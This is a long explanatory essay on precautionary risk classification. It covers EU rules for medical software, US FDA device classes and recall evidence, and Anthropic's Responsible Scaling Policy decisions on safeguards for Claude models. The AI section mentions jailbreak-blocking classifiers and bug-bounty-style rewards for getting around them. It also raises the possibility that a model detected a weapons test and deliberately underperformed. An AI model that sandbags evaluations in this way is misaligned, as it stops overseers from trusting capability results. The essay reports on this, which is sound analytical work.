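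A separate regulation, in effect since May 2022, made a similar change for laboratory tests, which it sorts into classes A to D. In 2021 the Commission estimated that about 8% of tests had needed a notified body under the old directive and that about 80% would need one under the new regulation. Demand for these examiners was therefore due to rise roughly tenfold, and by December 2025 there were only 19 notified bodies for tests. The EU has postponed the compliance deadlines twice, and the last now falls at the end of 2029.

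Because of the postponements, a developer that certified its own app as class I before May 2021 can keep selling it until the end of 2028 without a new certificate, provided, among other conditions, that it makes no significant change to the app's design or purpose. When examiners don't have time to apply a stricter class, introducing it can therefore leave the old, unexamined product on sale and discourage its maker from improving it. This resembles the earlier example of 160 cases and 80 inspections, except that here the unexamined cases include products people are already using.

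The total burden is harder to estimate. According to the Commission's proposal, the evaluation found "high and often disproportionate" compliance costs. A summary by the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) also lists administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report to health ministers, states that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices occurred. These findings cover devices in general, and software may have been affected more or less than implants.

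Pharma Deutschland's industry press release *MDR-Reform* (2026) reports an estimate that ending the duty to renew certificates would save about €227 million a year. It attributes the estimate to Germany, France and Denmark, which wanted to end the duty. The European market for medical technology is worth about €170 billion, so the saving would be roughly 0.13% of sales, though it would matter more to a company with ten employees than to one with ten thousand. The estimate leaves out products that companies never developed because certification would have cost too much.

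For medical software, C includes harm to patients' health. If a good melanoma program reaches clinics a year late, some patients will die of cancers it would have found. A regulator who counts only the harm from bad software will therefore set the class too high, even if money doesn't matter.

### The case for keeping software out of class I

Under the directives that the regulation replaced, much stand-alone software was in class I. A company could sell a phone app for assessing moles on the basis of its own declaration, without any independent expert examining it, and the app might falsely reassure a user who had melanoma. On this view, the move to class IIa corrects years of under-classification, and the number of products that moved measures how widespread it was.

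There is also a good reason to ignore probability when assigning the class. Until someone independent examines a program, its error rate is only the manufacturer's claim. If a low claimed error rate were enough for class I, a manufacturer could avoid outside review simply by claiming one. Class IIa means that somebody else should look at the evidence, not that the software is dangerous. This argument justifies an outside check for software that could do serious harm. It is much weaker for a program that predicts migraines, where even a high error rate would do little damage, and it doesn't explain why the class should stay the same after years of good evidence.

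The best-known scandals under the old law offer limited support for stricter classification. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) cites metal hip joints, surgical meshes and the breast implants that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled with industrial silicone, harming thousands of women. None of these products was software. The breast implants already had a notified body's approval, which the company violated, and a higher class would not have stopped it from deceiving its examiner. The evaluation attributes such failures to too little clinical data, weak oversight of notified bodies and poor reporting after sale, which are reasons to improve the checks within each class.

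Medtech Insight's *Criticisms About EU MDR’s Rule 11 For Software Classification Are ‘Unfounded’* reports that some specialists think the complaints about Rule 11 are overdone, but it also describes the rule as challenging to apply. It mentions a consultant who spent 300 hours writing a guide and received about 500 requests for it in a month. Companies evidently need a lot of help classifying their software, even if Rule 11 puts most of it in the right class.

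The evaluation found that the regulations were making devices safer and the system more transparent. Judging Rule 11 would require comparing the number of dangerous programs that notified bodies had stopped or improved with the number of harmless ones they had delayed. The published complaints are mostly about delay, because companies complain when their products are late, but patients don't know when a better program has protected them.

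### A proposed rule that starts in class I

The Commission's proposed Rule 11 starts software in class I, the lowest class, whereas a new kind of device in the United States starts in the highest. The proposed rule borrows from a 2014 framework by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which classifies software by the seriousness of the patient's situation and the purpose of the software's output. A Commission official told RAPS that the rule was meant to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid up-classification.

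The table shows the most likely intention. The framework names the category in the second column, though the proposal doesn't, and the other two columns make little sense without it.

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

In this reading, only two of the nine combinations lead to class I. A program that helps a doctor choose between hay fever treatments could fall under one of them.

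COCIR argues that the actual wording is even stricter and leaves no software in class I, the default. The text puts software in class IIa if its output is intended for a disease "in a non-serious situation", without limiting this to software that diagnoses or treats. Critical, serious and non-serious situations together cover every case, so every program for a disease would meet at least one condition for a higher class.

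Rule 3.5 makes this worse because it applies the stricter class when software meets the conditions for two. Software that only informs care in a critical situation meets the condition for class IIa, but it may also meet the broader condition for class III, which covers output for a disease in a critical situation with a risk of death. The top row of the table would then become class III, the middle row IIb and the bottom row IIa. The Commission presumably doesn't want this result, since it would defeat the purpose of the change, but a manufacturer can't rely on that. Legislators could fix the problem by adding the words "to diagnose or treat" in three places.

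COCIR's objection to the words "drive" and "inform" would still apply after that correction. In the 2014 framework, software that helps to make a diagnosis or spots early signs of disease drives care, while software that lists options or gathers information only informs it. Many programs do both. Under the present rule the difference seldom matters much, because both kinds usually need a notified body. COCIR, which represents manufacturers, warns that a company could describe its program as "informing" care to get a lower class, even if a competitor's nearly identical program "drives" it.

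The phrase "risk of causing" is also unclear, because the risk could come from the software's output, the disease or the wider situation. Melanoma, for example, can kill whatever the software does. If the disease's danger alone satisfies the phrase, the probability that the software adds to that danger still doesn't count, so the phrase has the same main weakness as "may cause".

### Professional oversight as an alternative

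COCIR would replace the distinction between "drive" and "inform" with whether a healthcare professional oversees the software's use. With oversight, software for critical or serious situations would be in class IIa. Without it, the software would be in class III for critical situations and class IIb for serious ones. Software for non-serious situations, such as predicting migraines or managing cholesterol, would be in class I either way. COCIR prefers a simpler version of this proposal with no class III. It argues that stand-alone software is rarely as dangerous as an implant, and that past patient data can test diagnostic software better than the clinical investigation that class III requires.

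Oversight is a sensible indicator because it affects how often an error reaches a patient, and it is easier to inspect than the difference between driving and informing. But COCIR defines oversight so broadly that the class drops from III to IIa whether a doctor approves every medication dose or watches a dashboard for signs that the software's performance is slipping. A doctor watching the dashboard might learn that the program is missing more melanomas than last year, but not which patients have the melanomas it missed.

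COCIR's own complaint about strategic wording applies here too. The manufacturer would state that its product is for use under professional oversight, and the hospital would decide how much oversight there is. COCIR requires the oversight to be effective and not just nominal, but somebody would have to check this in hospitals after the sale, when the class has already been set.

The melanoma software shows how much the choice of wording matters. The table compares a phone app that patients use alone with the official example's scanner software, which is used by a dermatologist who reviews every result.

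| Wording | Phone app for patients | Scanner software with a dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 today, read literally | III | III |
| Commission's proposal, read literally | III | III |
| Commission's proposal, as probably intended | III if it diagnoses, IIb if it only flags suspicious moles | IIb |
| COCIR's main proposal | III | IIa |
| COCIR's version without class III | IIb | IIa |

Under rule 3.3, the scanner's class sets a minimum of IIa. If the scanner were in class IIb, both of COCIR's results in the last column would also rise to IIb.

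None of these wordings would return melanoma software to class I, so a notified body would examine it in every case. The dispute over this product is about how thorough the examination should be and whether it should include a clinical investigation. The reform matters more for milder conditions, where it could remove the notified body altogether. Over-classification is also most plausible for those conditions, but the literal wording of the Commission's proposal would change nothing for them.

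### Where the reform stands

The Commission estimated the savings from its proposal but did not carry out a formal impact assessment. According to the Council's June report, none was considered necessary because the main features of the system would stay the same. That is a weak reason when the rule is meant to move products out of independent review. Legislators have an estimate of C but little to help them judge how many additional dangerous products would reach patients. Several governments told the Council they were wary of the combined effect of the simplifications.

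Testing organisations are more hostile. In July 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, accused the Commission of abandoning the precautionary principle in a press release, *Medizinprodukte*. It objected to fewer inspections and to the near-abolition of unannounced audits. Its members earn money from such checks and COCIR's members pay for them, so neither group is a neutral judge of how many are needed.

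The European Parliament's health committee voted on its version on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, it largely keeps the Commission's proposal. Pharma Deutschland reports that health ministers adopted the Council's position on 8 December and declined to abolish certificate renewal completely. In June the Council had expected the full Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text. Until it takes effect, manufacturers must classify their software under the current Rule 11.

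## New medical devices in the United States: the highest class by default

In Europe, software that fits none of the stricter rules falls into class I, the lowest class. In the United States, under section 513(f)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, the highest class, without anyone having to show that it is dangerous. The exception is a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold in a lower class.

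Few devices stay in class III, however. In fiscal year 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 4,151 submissions that claimed equivalence to an existing device and only 90 that sought approval for a new class III device or a major change to one, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. Because the default is strict and so few products remain under it, the procedure for leaving it determines most classifications, so most mistakes should happen there too. The evidence only partly supports this, since one of two well-known American failures happened during that procedure, but the other involved a device that never started in class III.

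### Doubt in the definition of class III

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* bases a device's class on what it takes to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and rules against misleading labels. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries, and FDA knows enough to write them. A device belongs in class III if there is too little information to tell whether either kind of control would be enough, and the device supports life, is of substantial importance to health, or presents "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

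A device can therefore be in class III because evidence is missing, even if nobody has found a danger. But if evidence is missing and the device meets none of the conditions about importance or risk, it belongs in class I. Under Congress's rule, the class of a device with missing evidence depends on how much harm a mistake could do, in line with the expected-loss cut-off described earlier.

New types of medical device start in class III by default, whether they are low-risk devices or heart implants. A device stays there until somebody asks FDA to move it. Unless it is moved, the U.S. Code's *Premarket approval* requires its maker to get an application approved before selling it.

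### Two ways out

Most manufacturers use 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. They compare the new device with a "predicate", a similar device already on the market. This comparison often relies on laboratory tests and descriptive analysis, whereas class III approval requires a clinical trial (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*).

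If there is no predicate, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the manufacturer proposes class I or II, explains why the controls for that class are enough, and supplies test results, including clinical data where relevant. FDA declines the request if the controls are inadequate, if the probable benefits don't outweigh the risks, or if the data are insufficient to decide. The device then stays in class III, even if the only problem is insufficient data, and its maker can't sell it without premarket approval or a successful new De Novo request.

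| Route | What the manufacturer must show | Submissions, fiscal 2025 | Average days to a decision, fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 4,151 | 127 |
| De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from general or special controls | 69 | 270 |
| Premarket approval (class III) | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from a clinical trial | 90 | 302 |

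Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 so that, according to FDA's guidance, neither the agency nor companies would waste resources on full approval for devices that didn't need it. At first, a manufacturer had to file a 510(k) it expected to fail, wait for the rejection, and then make its De Novo request within 30 days (FDA, *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)*). FDA Law Blog's *Long Time Passing* (2024), by lawyers who represent manufacturers, calls the route "basically a failure" for its first fifteen years. In 2012 Congress let manufacturers apply directly and set a 120-day target for FDA's review.

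The route then became faster, but not steadily. According to FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), the average decision time fell from 651 days for requests received in 2009 to 186 for those received in 2013. It rose to 369 for 2021 and was 277 for 2025, with some requests still pending. The fall began before the 2012 law, so the law may not be the only cause.

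The same data give a rough measure of how often the default is too strict. FDA had decided 205 of the De Novo requests it received in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, and it granted 94 of them (46%), each time concluding that class III was unnecessary. The other 111 don't show that the default was right, because 68 ended when the manufacturer withdrew or failed to answer in time, and FDA may have declined some of the rest for lack of data. The figures also exclude inventors who gave up before applying.

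Getting a device out of the highest class through De Novo is not easy. FDA granted 40% of the De Novo requests from fiscal 2024. That year, it found equivalence in 97% of the 510(k) submissions it decided for radiology devices, which include much of the AI software. The De Novo figure counts withdrawn and abandoned requests as failures, and the radiology figure is about 90% when counted the same way.

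### An AI device on its way to class II

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that photographs the gut as it passes through. A doctor then has thousands of images to review, and software can pick out the suspicious ones. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) records how FDA classified this software.

Because it had no predicate, the first such program would have started in class III. To move it to a lower class, its maker had to show that special controls could manage the risks. FDA screens a De Novo request for completeness within 15 days and aims to decide within 150 days of review. If FDA asks for more information, the review clock stops for up to 180 days. The 150 and 180 days add up to 330, which is almost exactly how long the slowest fifth of requests from fiscal 2024 took.

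FDA put the software in class II on 12 December 2023, with special controls for risks such as algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic interference. The classification has applied since 2023, although FDA didn't publish the order adding it to the federal regulations until 30 November 2026.

That decision also changed the route for competitors. *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (Federal Register, 2021) explains that later manufacturers of the same type of device can generally use the less burdensome 510(k) route. A second company would compare its program with the first and show that it meets the special controls. If FDA had left an important risk out of those controls, the omission could affect every later product too.

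A tumour missed by the software could kill a patient, so a literal reading of Europe's Rule 11 might put similar software in class III. The United States allows a lower class despite this danger if there is evidence that controls can manage it.

Most AI devices don't need this procedure. IntuitionLabs, a software company, counted 1,614 entries in FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. In an earlier analysis of 952 AI devices, reported by Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), the median review time was 134 days for 510(k) and 264 days for De Novo.

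The evidence for these devices is often limited. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports on an analysis of 903 AI-enabled devices. Of these, 505 (56%) had a clinical performance study available when FDA cleared them. Some of the other 398 may have had unpublished studies, and a program that only measures distances on a scan may not need a study. But outsiders can't easily check whether FDA was right to put these 398 devices in a lower class.

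### A software default that developers can leave by themselves

IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, has a default that looks equally strict. Under the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, the requirements for class C, the highest class, apply until a developer assigns a class. The classes are based on the harm a software failure could cause. Class A software poses no unacceptable risk, class B could cause a non-serious injury, and class C could cause serious injury or death.

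The developer assigns a class by assuming that the software will fail and working out what would happen, given the safeguards outside the software. Suppose a faulty program could make an infusion pump deliver a fatal dose. If a separate mechanical limiter reliably prevents that dose, the program may qualify for class B or even A. Without the limiter, the program stays in class C, however well the developer has tested it.

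The developer itself decides whether to move software out of class C and justifies the decision in writing. A regulator may examine the reasoning later, but the developer doesn't need permission. The default therefore prevents anyone from treating software as low-risk simply because they haven't analysed it. It doesn't protect against a wrong analysis, such as one that relies on a limiter that fails along with the software.

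### Why the default may not matter

A simple calculation shows when a strict default helps. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new devices truly need class III, and every manufacturer applies to leave it. If reviewers wrongly release a share r of the dangerous devices and wrongly hold back a share h of the other 950, then

under-classified devices = 50r, and over-classified devices = 950h.

Neither formula includes the default class. If r is 10%, five dangerous devices end up in a lower class, and if r is 40%, twenty do. The result would be the same if all 1,000 devices started in class I and the same review moved some of them up. A strict default changes the outcome when a manufacturer doesn't apply, or when reviewers lack the evidence to decide and the device stays in its default class.

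Estimating r requires knowing which cleared devices belonged in class III. Researchers have mostly counted recalls instead. FDA also classifies recalls, but in the reverse order, so a class I recall is the most serious.

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined how the devices in 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. FDA had judged that all of these recalls could involve serious health problems or death. It had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19%) in class III. The 71%, which critics of 510(k) often cite, doesn't show that the route is riskier, because far more devices use it.

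Dubin and colleagues provide the missing numbers for a later period. They tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for every device that FDA cleared through 510(k) or originally approved in class III from 2008 to 2017.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Had a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
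| Estimated probability of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

The 510(k) devices made up 98.9% of the total, so they would account for about 99% of recalled devices if both routes were equally risky. Their share in the earlier study was much lower, at 71%. If the mix of devices was similar, this suggests that class III devices had more than their share of serious recalls. After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that class III devices had 2.7 times the rate of recalls and 7.3 times the rate of class I recalls.

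Correct sorting would produce roughly this pattern, since class III is supposed to contain the more dangerous devices. The pattern doesn't show that premarket approval makes devices less safe, or how many of the 216 cleared devices with a class I recall should have been in class III.

The comparison also depends on what counts as one device. The maker of a class III device can get approval for changes through supplements, and FDA still treats the result as the original device, even after dozens of changes. A significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new clearance, which adds another device to the count. Somberg and colleagues probably counted supplements as separate devices. They found that 0.45% of nearly 6,000 class III devices had a class I recall. By that count, class III devices look safer than the 510(k) devices in the table, but neither counting method treats the two routes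 alike.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues point out that DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, yet the hip implant had a class II recall and the stapler had a class I recall. The maker of the Essure sterilization implant withdrew it without a formal recall.

A more recent study, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, adds more years of data but does not include a comparison with class III devices. It covers 48,376 devices cleared over 16 years. Manufacturers recalled 6.2% of those for plastic surgery and 11.4% of the rest. Groups of devices cleared through the same route can evidently have quite different recall rates, which a single average would not show.

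### Staplers and mesh

Surgeons use staplers inside the body to close and cut tissue. If one misfires, the patient may bleed or bowel contents may leak into the abdomen. The FDA nevertheless kept these staplers in class I, with other hand-held surgical instruments, until October 2021, when it moved them to class II.

FDA had allowed some manufacturers to report known malfunctions in periodic summaries, which didn't appear in its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database had 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions for 2016, while the summaries had nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. Over several years, the hidden reports numbered in the tens of thousands. A surgeon who checked the public database would have had little reason to question the staplers' class.

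The class III default did not apply here, because staplers were on sale before 1976 and new ones could join an existing low-risk type. As with the H2N2 influenza virus, an old classification made the hazard look settled. A higher class would have required manufacturers to provide more evidence before selling a new stapler. It would not by itself have made the reports public, because the summary arrangement also covered some class III devices.

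Transvaginal mesh fits the predicted pattern better. Surgeons had long used synthetic mesh to repair hernias, and some began implanting it through the vagina to support pelvic organs that had dropped out of place. In 2002 FDA used the 510(k) process to clear the first mesh product specifically for this operation, as a class II device. Mesh in this position could wear through the surrounding tissue and lead to pain, infection and further operations.

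FDA warned in 2011 that serious complications were not rare. It moved the mesh to class III in January 2016, which required manufacturers to prove it safe and effective. In April 2019 FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not done so. If the first product had stayed in class III in 2002, its maker would have needed that evidence before the first sale.

Risk can build up over repeated equivalence decisions even if each comparison is reasonable. As a hypothetical example, if each new device were 5% riskier than its predicate, the newest device after ten steps would be 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times as risky as the first. New devices can also be safer than old ones. But a manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, so nobody has to add up the changes along the chain.

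In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended phasing out the 510(k) route. FDA replied that it should keep and improve the route. Manufacturers argued that serious recalls of cleared devices were rare, and Dubin and colleagues later found that more than 99% of the 510(k) devices they followed had no class I recall. But recall rates can understate harm, because recalls miss cases like Essure and because one widely used device can injure thousands of people.

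Ending the 510(k) route would also greatly increase FDA's workload. If all 4,151 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2025 had required full approval, FDA would have had about 47 times as many full-approval applications to review. Requiring clinical evidence when a manufacturer wants to use an existing material for a riskier operation would be a narrower remedy, and it would have covered the mesh.

### Moving a type of device to another class

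De Novo moves a new type of device out of class III before anyone sells it. FDA can later change the type's class in either direction, on its own initiative or in response to a petition, if new information justifies the change. It must publish a proposed order with the evidence, consult an expert panel and consider public comments before issuing a final order. To move a device from class III to class II, FDA must find that special controls would provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

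Moving a type of device out of class III can take decades. FDA approved the first program for marking possible cancers on mammograms in 1998, as a class III device, and moved such programs to class II in 2020. A De Novo applicant wants to start selling and can hold FDA to a review target. A company that already has class III approval may have less reason to ask for a lower class, because the approval requirement keeps competitors out.

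The largest current effort to move devices to a lower class involves high-risk diagnostic tests. FDA announced in January 2024 that it intended to reclassify most class III tests to class II, mainly tests for infections and tests that match patients with drugs. Gayed (2026), in *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests*, an article for investors, describes a proposal to reclassify the tissue tests that determine whether a cancer patient gets a targeted drug. These tests have been in class III since 1998. A manufacturer would pay $28,653 for a 510(k) instead of $636,732 for premarket approval. One of the two dominant manufacturers had asked for the change, so an established company doesn't always prefer the higher barrier.

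Gayed writes that FDA's own count of safety problems supports the proposal. The recall data are consistent with that, but sparse. Of the 73 pathology and microbiology devices that FDA approved in class III from 2008 to 2017, none had a class I recall by the end of 2019. By the 3/n rule used earlier, the true share could still be as high as 4%, about five times the share for 510(k) devices. These tests also had to pass class III review, so their record can't show how tests would perform without it.

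A wrong result can deny a patient an effective cancer drug or expose them to one that won't help, so the special controls would have to ensure accuracy without a full approval. In mid-November 2026 the change for tissue tests was only a proposal, and new tests of this kind still needed class III approval.

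## Frontier AI models given stronger safeguards because danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, even though it had not determined that the model needed them. The United States takes a similar approach to new types of medical device, which stay in the highest class until someone supplies the evidence to move them. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took comparable precautions with their own models. The precaution was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but no model appears to have moved back to the lower tier since. When similar doubts arose about the next threshold, Anthropic relied on its own judgement and left its models in the tier below.

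### What a rule-out has to show

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised stronger safeguards. It concerns what a model can do, whereas EU law also considers the computation used to train it. Anthropic set out its thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It called the matching sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after laboratory biosafety levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company also committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

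The relevant threshold for Opus 4 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines it as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Under the policy as Anthropic then described it, the stronger safeguards applied to a model that reached the threshold. They also applied in cases of doubt, when the company had not yet found a model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

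Ruling out a danger means showing that a model is below a threshold. Failing to prove that it is above the threshold is not enough. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of people's success rate at a dangerous task, and a trial compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. The trial can end in three ways.

| 95% interval for the model's effect on success | Conclusion | Tier under the doubt rule |
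|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4.0 times | Threshold crossed | Higher |
| 1.2 to 2.8 times | Unresolved | Higher |
| 0.9 to 1.6 times | Threshold ruled out | Lower |

A small or badly run trial gives a wide interval, which usually falls in the middle row. The doubt rule therefore gives the party that wants the lower tier a reason to test well, as it does with water quality.

Most tests of AI models are much cheaper than such a trial. They use written questions or computer tasks as stand-ins for the real ability. A model that gets basic virology questions wrong is unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so a low score helps rule out that danger. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model could guide a novice, because laboratory work takes more than knowledge. As models start to do well on the easy tests, developers lose their cheapest way to rule out danger, but the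 high scores don't prove that the models are dangerous.

By 2026, several biology tests had become too easy for frontier models. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main ones and found that models had reached the ceiling on a widely used set of long-form questions. No single test they examined was still hard enough, accepted by several companies, and broad enough to cover the whole path from planning to attack.

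### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to keep the baseline safeguards, called ASL-2. But it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. After its release, Anthropic decided to use the stronger ASL-3 safeguards on its next top model, even if tests had not yet shown that they were necessary. The company wanted to have them ready before they were needed and expected to need practice in running them. The results for Opus 4 supported a decision Anthropic had already largely made.

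Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several weapons tests. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring a virus, used software tools more effectively, and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. The tests also included knowledge questions, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials that compared people with and without the model's help, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025).

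None of this showed that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that it was still evaluating Opus 4 at launch. The doubt rule let the company release the model before it had determined the model's status. In the 2026 laboratory method, by contrast, work on an organism with no risk group has to wait for a committee.

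Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2. It also improved on 3.7 Sonnet, but only modestly, and did not approach the threshold. The rule of applying stronger safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out therefore put two models released by the same company on the same day in different tiers, despite a common worry that such rules push everything into the top tier.

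The stronger safeguards protect against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

| | Baseline (ASL-2) | Added for Opus 4 (ASL-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Separate AI classifiers that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones, later review of conversations, and rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers |
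| Theft | Defences against opportunistic thieves | More than 100 controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems |

The classifiers are the safeguard that users notice. To train them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but are relevant to weapons, then generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences, because an attacker would need help many times over a long project. They don't aim to block single facts that anyone can look up. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

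Anthropic also said that if it concluded Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, it "may remove or adjust" the ASL-3 protections. This provision is weaker than the European rule for modified microorganisms, under which a user can submit evidence to an authority that must answer within a fixed time. Anthropic set no deadline for finishing its evaluation and did not specify which results would be enough to justify a downgrade. It would also both request the downgrade and decide whether to approve it.

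### The complaint about earlier promises

On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest commitments, a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The article noted that the policy updated on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release, still didn't define ASL-4, yet Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards.

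Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. It later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. This answers part of the complaint, because a company can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold before designing the safeguards that crossing it would require, just as a laboratory can tell that it doesn't need BSL-4 without having plans for a BSL-4 building.

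The original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests chosen in advance to show that a model was getting close to the next level. The 2025 policy did not specify them in that detail. Without such tests, outsiders can't tell whether a company judged its model safe by its original standard or by one it chose after seeing the results. The British officials who met to discuss water quality wanted to prevent this when they agreed to set their method before anyone saw the data.

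Obsolete also objected that Anthropic itself judges whether it is complying, and that a breach carries no penalty except damage to its reputation. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company's board must approve changes, in consultation with a trust set up to hold the company accountable. That makes changes slower, but the board is still part of the company.

### The policy of February 2026

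Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a threshold and the company could not be certain of safety. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz is an independent writer who reviews each major model's safety documents in detail. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the commitments Anthropic abandoned included a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

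The ASLs moved to an appendix, and the published thresholds took over their role. Two of these thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and roughly continues the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage.

The test for crossing a threshold also became less definite. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.2, from April 2026, no longer specified in advance which results would show that a model had crossed one. Instead, a developer should make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. This still puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is the most important part of a doubt rule. But the company that wants to release the model also judges how compelling the argument has to be.

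### The threshold for novel weapons

By the time of the new policy, Anthropic already had trouble showing that its models were below the upper threshold. Anterola and colleagues summarise trials in which the company measured how much its models improved people's written laboratory plans. Opus 4 improved them by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, by a factor of 1.97, just below the warning line of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the true value for Opus 4.5 could easily be above 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. This may have been noise, or the model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

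Anthropic said that ruling out the upper threshold was "less clear" for both models, but it did not move either to a higher level. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was the right level for Opus 4.6 but thought the process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for a later model.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold then became a problem. In April 2026, the threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged in its documents for Opus 4.7 that, taking those words at face value, "many models already" gave significant help. It considered that reading too literal and judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold.

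A month later, Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms, records that to meet the threshold a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists across the whole development of a novel weapon. This narrows the threshold, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing its scarcest member meets the old definition but not the new one.

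Anthropic had a fair argument for the change, since a threshold that many models have already crossed with no sign of the predicted harm is a poor guide to when to add safeguards. But it raised the threshold after its models had arguably reached it. In that situation, an outsider cannot tell whether the company was correcting the policy or conveniently weakening it, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic's own page lists five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

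### Extra safeguards without a higher tier

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document on capabilities and risks that accompanies the model), Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the new threshold, CB-2. It still applied expanded safeguards that restrict access to dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic had done the same for Mythos 5, and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same approach. Like a BSL-2+ laboratory, these models have some of the precautions of a higher tier without being in it.

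The evidence on Mythos 5.1 shows how much judgement these decisions involve. Experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has given any of the company's models a 4.

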